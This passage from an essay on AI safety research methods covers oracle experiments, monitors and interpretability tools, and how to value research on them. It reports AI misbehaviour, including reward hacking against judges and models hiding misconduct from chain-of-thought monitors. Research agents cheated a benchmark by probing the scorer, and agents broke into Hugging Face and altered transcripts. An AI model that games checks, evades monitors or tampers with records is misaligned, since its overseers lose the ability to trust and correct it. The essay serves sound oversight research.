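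*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model against one set of probes and tested it with another. With DPO, training on probes preserved probe accuracy better than training on a separate toxicity classifier. Retraining the probes afterwards often restored similar accuracy. An experiment with a fixed probe may therefore underestimate what a developer could achieve by updating it.

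The reward-hacking experiments by Wong and colleagues are less encouraging. They compared four language-model judges that were about equally accurate before training. Models trained against one of the more capable judges solved 19.4% of the programming problems, while those trained against the standard judge solved 12.7%. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with probes and the strongest penalty tested, 40% of runs collapsed, leaving the model with less than half its original success rate. More pressure from an imperfect monitor can therefore reduce the ability that the training was meant to improve.

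### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can avoid much of this pressure by using a detector only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model only 10% of the time. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

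If the developer trains 100 models and tests them afterwards, 9 of the 10 aligned models will pass on average, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, the post puts the chance at about 10%, the same as with no test. The second figure is a judgement that assumes a small change is enough for any misaligned model to pass.

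Keeping the test out of training also makes partial progress more valuable. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. A perfect test would raise it to 100% if at least one idea works.

The advantage shrinks if aligned models are rare or the test is weak. In the post's example, 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, so a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that training ideas may succeed or fail together. If none works, a tenth of the models will still pass the original test, so a developer who keeps trying will accept a misaligned model after ten attempts on average.

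Others question whether developers should keep every detector out of training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, notes that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment, and argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using such measures more in training, while accepting that this also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Neel Nanda's post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* treats the risk as an empirical question. One participant in the discussion calls a held-out detector the central requirement.

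A held-out detector can still lose accuracy if it shares weaknesses with the one used in training. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three held-out judges lost 30% to 34%. The intervals for the held-out judges are wide (12% to 48% for the smallest loss), but all three exclude zero. To learn what a reserve detector can add, experimenters should therefore test it on models already trained against another detector.

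Training a model only on its final output can make its reasoning less useful for monitoring, even though no detector is used on that reasoning, as Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) show in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

Developers may also break the separation by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' written reasoning to training signals. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

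## What can serve as ground truth for an interpretability tool?

In the coding experiments, hidden tests showed which answers were hacks. Interpretability tools read a model's internals. Researchers want to use them on questions that usually have no such ground truth, such as whether a model is deceiving someone or what a pattern in its activations means. To simulate a perfect tool, an experimenter must build a case with a known answer or settle for an approximation. Any ceiling the experiment finds applies to that stand-in, and may not apply to the problem researchers care about.

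### Why deception is hard to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

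A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably responding to the name as a trigger, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To tell whether the model aims to change a user's beliefs, a researcher would have to vary what the user believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

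Role-play makes labelling harder. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility. The President asks the agent whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

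A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Its false statements about its identity may therefore not have been lies.

Wrong labels distort an oracle run. Suppose a test set has 100 answers labelled as deceptive, of which 70 are role-play and 30 are strategic deception. A detector that catches every strategic case and ignores role-play has a true positive rate of 30%. It seems to have 70 points of headroom, but it has none for a developer who worries only about strategic deception.

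Labels are clearer when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But if researchers rely on such statements, they will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, and a detector that only recognises the written statements will look perfect. Smith and colleagues had also hoped to train a known belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief. They concluded that checking whether the model had adopted the belief raises the same difficulties. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check even harder.

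### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting a behaviour in a model and testing whether an auditor can find it. In one auditing game in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess.

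The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when given the best extra tool. That tool had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, and did not use the audited model's internals.

An auditor would succeed every time if told the planted behaviour, so the best tool leaves 42 points of headroom. This ceiling is true by definition and doesn't show how much an auditor would gain from better evidence. In one case, the planted behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on. One tool's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Accurate evidence can therefore fail to raise the success rate, which is the masking seen in the financial agent.

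The result also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods to discourage confession, one of which explicitly penalised it. For models trained on documents without the penalty, tools that read or alter the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with the penalty, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

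These models might have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) controlled for this by training small models to show the same quirk about equally often. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. They identified it 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating a directly trained model's answers.

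Szablewski and colleagues also mixed the quirk into a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, to imitate how a behaviour might arise naturally. The activation oracles then succeeded only 10.8% of the time. Most planted behaviours in current tests may therefore be unrealistically easy to read, perhaps because the text used to plant them has an unnatural style that leaves traces.

That would make success on planted behaviours an optimistic estimate of success on natural ones. But planting can also make a behaviour harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured how much training had damaged 19 of the models with these quirks. The logit lens, which translates activations at intermediate stages into the words they most favour, recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The training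 method may have caused both differences, so this doesn't prove that damage hides quirks. Still, experimenters can't assume that a test on planted behaviours overestimates success on natural ones.

### Networks whose workings are known

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what the model does, but not how its internals produce it. Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, so the experimenter knows which part carries out each step. InterpBench is a collection of small networks that researchers trained to compute their answers through a chosen circuit. Their weights are more natural than those of compiled networks.

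With such a network, an experimenter can measure exactly how much of the true circuit a tool recovers, and can replace the tool's output with the true circuit wherever that output is used. The resulting upper bound applies only to small networks running algorithms that someone had already written down. It can't show whether knowing the circuit of a large model would be as useful, or whether a tool could find a mechanism nobody had thought of.

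### Feature dictionaries learned with labels

A sparse autoencoder is meant to break a model's activations into meaningful parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training uses no labels, and nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check the dictionary directly.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses labels to build a reference dictionary for one narrow task. The small model GPT-2 has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each sentence is labeled with three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice and the order in which they first appear. The paper computes features for each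 attribute from these labels.

They then tested how well each dictionary could change the model's answer. To see what a perfect edit would do, they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence containing, for example, a different name. A good dictionary should come close to this effect by changing only a few features. The dictionaries learned with labels did well, and those from sparse autoencoders did worse. When two attributes were present, an autoencoder tended to learn only the one with the larger effect on the activations. It also tended to split a two-way distinction into many features without a clear meaning.

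The labelled dictionary shows that a better result is possible on this task, but it doesn't show that its own result is the best possible. People chose the three attributes, and the model may divide up the task differently. Makelov and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting the editing test use any features, regardless of their meaning. A dictionary learned without labels could therefore, in principle, beat the labelled one.

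Later researchers built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew the true dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each activation was a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 features. Three kinds of autoencoder accounted for 67–73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth recovered nearly all the features in one of two versions of the experiment. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

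*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses an oracle to test the benchmarks themselves. Alongside 35 trained autoencoders, the researchers included a "perfect oracle" with 4,096 true features and their exact values, and several dictionaries with random or shuffled weights. If a benchmark ranks a trained autoencoder above the perfect oracle, the benchmark may be at fault.

But the perfect dictionary is perfect only for the features it contains, and it leaves out three quarters of the 16,384 features in the artificial data. An autoencoder of the same size that blends several features into one could reconstruct the activations better while representing each feature worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a related problem on data of this kind, where one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. All these experiments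 also assume that real activations are sums of a few features, which is an unproven hypothesis about language models.

### Ceilings from correct labels

Labels also provide a ceiling in research on eliciting what a model knows about questions that people can't answer reliably. Researchers test a method on questions with known answers, hiding the labels from it and giving them to a reference method whose performance serves as the ceiling.

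In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used two references of this kind: a prompt containing correctly labelled examples and a probe trained on correct labels. They compared these with methods that use no labels, and with probes trained on an easier task in the hope that they would work on a harder one.

The methods without correct labels often found the wrong thing. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods also sorted political statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use,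 where nobody has correct labels to check against.

A common way to report such results is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline).

Suppose a weak model labels 60% of cases correctly. A stronger model trained on those labels reaches 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels reaches 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. The denominator is the headroom from replacing the weak labels with ground truth, measured from the weak model's own score. PGR is the share of that headroom that the method captures.

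The PGR depends heavily on the ceiling. If better training on the same correct labels raised the ceiling to 85%, the PGR would fall to 0.4 even though the method hadn't changed. If the ceiling were only 62%, a one-point error in the method's measured score would move the PGR by 0.5. Published PGRs are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also give the underlying scores.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used this measure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to test whether AI agents could do alignment research. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The ceiling was the student's performance after training on ground-truth labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running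 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. A method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. They suspect they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model. The agents had nearly closed the gap for one pair of small models, but that result is weak evidence of the gap's size elsewhere.

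### How a method can beat a labelled ceiling

A PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is the result of one training procedure, not the best result that correct labels allow. One of the agents' methods combined the predictions of 16 trained models. If the ceiling comes from a single model, such a combination could beat it even if its models were trained on slightly worse labels.

The reference method may also have unsuitable training data. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Accurate labels don't help a probe trained only on safe commands, because it has no malicious ones to learn from. A probe trained on the unrelated task of comparing numbers avoided this problem. With the larger of two Llama models, it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other method without correct labels exceeded 0.75 when at least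 99% of the training commands were safe.

A "ceiling" based on poor labels would be easy to beat. In one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), human labels were only 60% accurate, and prompting a model with them failed to bring out everything it could do. In another task from the same paper, the correct answer was whichever poem mentioned the sun. This arbitrary preference would be obvious from the labels, and a ceiling based on them would be valid. But a method without labels could not reach that ceiling, because it has no way to discover the preference, and it did no better than chance.

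A method can also beat the ceiling by cheating. The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could work out a correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five cases they were least sure of. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answer without help from either model. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

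### Is the tool reading the internals or the text?

A tool can also get the right answer without doing what its users think it does. Activation oracles learn mainly by predicting the words near an activation, so they can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may answer from general knowledge without using the activations.

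The researchers devised three tasks in which reconstructing the text would not help, and the oracles did no better or barely better than chance on all three. Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They couldn't identify what was confusing a model about a logic puzzle with missing information. They also couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user if its written reasoning didn't mention the user.

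Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) dispute the last of these results in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They found that the oracles tended to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 50%. But the oracles leaned more towards "Yes" when the model was trying to please the user. Given two random cases, one where the model was trying to please the user and one where it wasn't, the oracles leaned more towards "Yes" on the first 83% of the time. The oracles therefore had a useful signal that counting right answers missed. This finding doesn't explain the failure on arithmetic, which wasn't a yes-or-no task.

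Two controls would help to separate these possibilities. One is a floor run, which asks the oracle the same question without the activations. The other gives the question to a language model that sees only the text. Suppose an activation oracle answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with activations and 55% without them, while the text-only model answers 66% correctly. The activations then raise the oracle's accuracy by 15 points, but someone who already has the text gains only 4 points by using the oracle instead of the text-only model.

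Bauer and colleagues built this comparison into their training data. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. On a separate task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original activation oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given activations from the last 50 words or word fragments, better than a model that read the full text. It scored 1.26 with only the final activation, so testing it with a single activation would have underestimated its ability.

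A model can also reveal the answer in conversation. *Pando* (2026) tests tools on models with a planted decision rule, such as a rule for when to buy a car, so the researchers know which facts determine each answer. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as every tool that used their internals. A tool may therefore appear to succeed only because the researchers hadn't asked the model well enough.

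The models also have to be able to answer questions. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that they had become worse at general conversation. One, trained to reply with a single "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. This damage makes questioning less effective, so tools that read the internals look more valuable than they would be with an intact model.

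### Does the natural case resemble the planted one?

Even a carefully planted behaviour can't show whether natural behaviours look the same inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies natural behaviours, using experiments on the prompt as ground truth. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

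In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a function that picks a random number, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names were therefore a cause of the error, which nobody had planted.

The researchers then asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The result was the same with two other predictor models and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

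Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can succeed just by looking for the odd item. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually a visible part of the prompt, so the auditor has to learn which part matters. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool's verbal descriptions of the activations included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

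The researchers didn't let the predictor edit the prompt or alter the activations, since it could then have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Some results may be impossible to predict without running that experiment, so nobody knows how much a perfect reading of the activations would have helped. The test also covers only three tools, and only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. Developers already use interpretability tools to check whether a model is behaving well because it has silently recognised a test, and a prompt edit may not be able to explain that behaviour.

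## How far does a bound on a component bound research into it?

An oracle run measures what a perfect component would add to one pipeline. A funder pays for research, which may produce nothing usable, or may produce a method that developers apply in places the experimenter never tested. If research replaces today's monitor c₀ with a better one, c₁, its net return is

R = Σ N_p [M_p(c₁) − M_p(c₀)] + K − C.

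The sum covers every pipeline p that adopts the new monitor, including ones nobody has designed yet. M_p is the average benefit per case in that pipeline, N_p is the number of cases it handles, K is the value of whatever else the research makes possible, and C is the cost of the research. In the monitor example, the oracle run limits one bracket to 0.32 stopped actions per harmful action, but it doesn't limit K or the brackets for other pipelines.

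### Uses nobody had planned

K can come from a tool that doesn't fit into any existing pipeline. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so.

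*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An oracle run on a pipeline whose monitor returns only yes or no would have shown no benefit from these text descriptions, because nothing downstream could read them.

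The brackets can grow too, as when a perfect reviewer raised the monitor's headroom from 32 to 40.

But a funder can't credit every programme with unlimited spillovers. Research on reviewers or on safer training may also have unexpected uses. Spillovers are a reason to prefer monitor research only if it produces more of them per dollar than the alternatives, and an advocate should have some evidence of that, such as how often earlier results in the field were put to a second use.

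### What gets lost before deployment

The return can also fall far short of the ceiling, even when a good component already exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running. Running it might have been enough to prevent the break-in, and a more accurate monitor would have made no difference if nobody had switched it on.

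Interpretability tools didn't contribute either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations might have been harder to tamper with, but Henry found no mention of them in METR's 91 pages. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't.

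A method may also work in the test and fail elsewhere, as one from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did in the company's production training system. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes some checks for this. AI agents developed methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception, in small open models. The researchers measured "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a method closed. They then tried the methods in multi-turn audits and on a model 4.5 times larger. The best method for deception still helped in both. This is better evidence about deployment than the original score, although it doesn't cover the largest models.

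### How health economists value a study

Health economists have a standard procedure for using an upper bound on the value of research to decide whether to fund it. They start with the EVPPI, the value of learning one uncertain input perfectly. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the analyst multiplies the per-person EVPPI by the number of present and future people the decision will affect. The number of people is uncertain, so the analyst repeats the calculation with other plausible values.

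In the breast-cancer model described earlier, removing all uncertainty was worth 3.37 quality-adjusted life years per year. NICE, the UK body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost, values a quality-adjusted life year at about £20,000 to £30,000, so removing the uncertainty would be worth £67,000 to £101,000 a year. If the treatment decision stood for ten years, the total would be about £1 million at most. A £2 million trial could not pay for itself in that period even if it removed all the uncertainty in the model.

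A ceiling above the study's cost doesn't settle the matter, because no real study provides perfect information. The analyst therefore calculates the expected value of sample information (EVSI). If y stands for the data that the study will produce, then

EVSI = min_d E[L(d, θ)] − E_y[min_d E[L(d, θ) | y]].

This is the EVPPI formula with the study's data in place of the true value. Subtracting the cost of the study gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), and the best sample size is the one with the highest ENBS.

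In the release decision, the developer's average loss without further information is 4.5. Suppose the developer can order audits of each model, and each audit costs 0.5. The audits have the same error rates as the earlier probe, and their errors are independent.

| Audits per model | Average loss | EVSI | Cost of audits | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.450 | 2.050 | 0.5 | 1.550 |
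| 2 | 1.255 | 3.245 | 1.0 | 2.245 |
| 3 | 1.166 | 3.334 | 1.5 | 1.834 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 3.993 | 2.0 | 1.993 |

The developer should order two audits. Perfect information is worth 4.5, and that ceiling alone might suggest paying for up to nine.

A programme to build a better monitor may fail to build one, whereas a medical trial of a given size nearly always returns data. The analyst therefore has to account for the chance of success separately.

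### The same calculation for a monitor

Suppose a research programme has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the new monitor will close half of the headroom of 32, and developers will adopt it in a fifth of their systems. Over all systems, the expected gain per hundred harmful actions is

32 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28.

With the same adoption, a perfect monitor that was certain to arrive would gain 32 × 0.2 = 6.4. The ceiling is therefore five times the expected gain.

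To compare this with a budget, the funder needs the number of harmful actions and the value of stopping each one. Say there are 10,000 harmful actions a year, the monitor stays useful for five years, and stopping one action is worth $5,000. The programme would stop 640 actions on average, worth $3.2 million. The ceiling is 3,200 actions, worth $16 million. If the programme costs $5 million, the funder can't reject it on the basis of the ceiling, but should expect to lose $1.8 million.

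Spillovers could reverse that conclusion. A one-in-ten chance of a discovery worth $30 million elsewhere adds $3 million to the expected value, which turns the loss into a gain of $1.2 million. But if new models made the monitor obsolete after one year, its direct value would be only $640,000.

The cost of research is also changing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that its AI agents cost $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for training models. If such agents can do more of the research, programmes that can achieve only small gains may become worth funding.

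Headroom is the only one of the four numbers in the product that the experiment measured, and it is also the least uncertain. Its upper confidence limit was 40, a quarter above the estimate. A cautious funder might put the share closed anywhere from 20% to 80%, the chance of success from 10% to 70%, and adoption from 5% to 50%. The expected gain then ranges from 0.03 to 8.96 stopped actions per hundred, a 280-fold difference. The top of that range is above the "ceiling" of 6.4 because that ceiling was calculated with adoption fixed at a fifth of systems.

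Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are correlated, for example because developers are more likely to adopt a monitor that works well. Suppose half of the possible successes close 80% of the headroom and reach 35% of systems, while the other half close 20% and reach 5%. The averages are still 50% and 20%, but the expected gain is 1.86 rather than 1.28.

### Asking experts instead

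A funder could skip the oracle run and ask experienced researchers which programme looks best, since the missing factors in the product come from such judgements anyway. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about research proposals and how well AI models can predict their preferences.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

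Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, where chance is 50%. Agreement rose to 68% only when the first researcher also reported strong confidence after the discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that preference 77% of the time.

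That figure therefore describes the easy cases. A funder choosing between two plausible proposals is probably closer to the 53%, and a second expert may give the opposite advice. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before discussing them. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the raters had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. If the 92 pairs were independent, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The true range is wider because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

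The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

The benchmark doesn't record which proposals would have led to useful results, so a model could beat 77% by learning what these researchers like, without getting better at choosing useful research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses later published papers as its reference. AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the field's 2026 papers. The proposals fell well short of the papers, and in blinded expert review the largest gap was in expected success. But researchers can all pursue the same poor idea, so matching later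 papers doesn't prove that a proposal is valuable either.

Neither benchmark gives a funder reason to prefer an expert's guess about headroom to a measurement of it. The designers of the captioning system found out that they had guessed wrong about their own product only when they ran the experiment. Experts are more useful for estimating the chance of success and the likely adoption, neither of which an oracle run measures.

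### The dispute over interpretability

Much of the disagreement about interpretability concerns these unmeasured factors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. He says it might also allow models to be used in safety-critical settings that developers now avoid because they can't fully set limits on a model's behaviour. An oracle run could show how many harmful answers would remain if a filter recognised every jailbreak, but not whether a hospital or a bank would then trust the model.

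A related argument is that developers need interpretability to get reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, once believed this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The best interpretability tools also make errors, and a failure to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda doubts that either approach will lead to highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, by which he roughly means safeguards with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

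An oracle run can't test this forecast, because the run assumes a perfect detector and it's doubtful that one can be built. Even checking that a real detector had reached 99.9% would be hard. By the 3/n rule, the detector would have to catch about 3,000 independent cases of deception without a miss, and nobody has a reliable set of labelled cases.

Researchers could use degraded oracles to measure how much such reliability would help. In the monitor example, the reviewer stops 80% of flagged actions, so raising the monitor's true positive rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop only 0.72 more actions per hundred, and about 20 would still get past the reviewer. Extreme reliability in a monitor adds little until the rest of the pipeline is nearly as reliable.

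Nanda still wants interpretability in a portfolio of safeguards, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 10% of harmful actions, and a probe misses 40%. An oracle in place of the probe would catch every harmful action the first monitor misses. The real probe would catch 60% of these if the two monitors' mistakes were independent, but could catch none or all of them if they weren't. The portfolio argument depends on how much the mistakes overlap, which only a test with the real probe can measure.

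Some critics in the comments on Nanda's post were more hopeful. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception might be. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they cover. A third argued that companies train a model's outputs heavily to sound friendly, so in real products its internals may be a more reliable guide than its words. This last claim is about how real signals degrade under training, an effect that ground truth doesn't capture because it doesn't degrade.

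*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, argues that for almost any goal, some other method is probably better than interpretability. An oracle run could support this claim in particular cases by showing that a method that doesn't use the model's internals already performs almost as well as ground truth, which would leave interpretability little to add. In AuditBench, by contrast, auditors using the best such method still scored 42 points below perfect. That leaves room for interpretability to improve the score, but doesn't show that it could.

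Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the pessimism about what is achievable. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that nobody can study a neuron without first untangling them. Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this to ordinary design faults in an early image model. In networks with later design improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, researchers are more likely to reach a full account of how they work than Nanda supposed, but the headroom from having one would be the same.

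The large interpretability teams have moved towards work that produces results sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the move by Nanda's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which experiments can show progress. In a talk at the time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work at Anthropic in which simply adding a direction to a model's activations worked better than complex methods.

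Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. The team had long aimed to explain networks fully, but Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that developers need to find out why models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

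An oracle run could test the first of these reasons. Experimenters could plant misbehaviour that a model carries out without mentioning it, keep the existing monitor of written reasoning, and add perfect knowledge of the model's unspoken intentions. If the added knowledge stopped few further incidents, the case for new monitors would be weaker, at least for that kind of misbehaviour. The choice between 18 months of practical work and a longer attempt at full understanding also depends on how likely each is to succeed and how soon, and ground truth can't provide those estimates.
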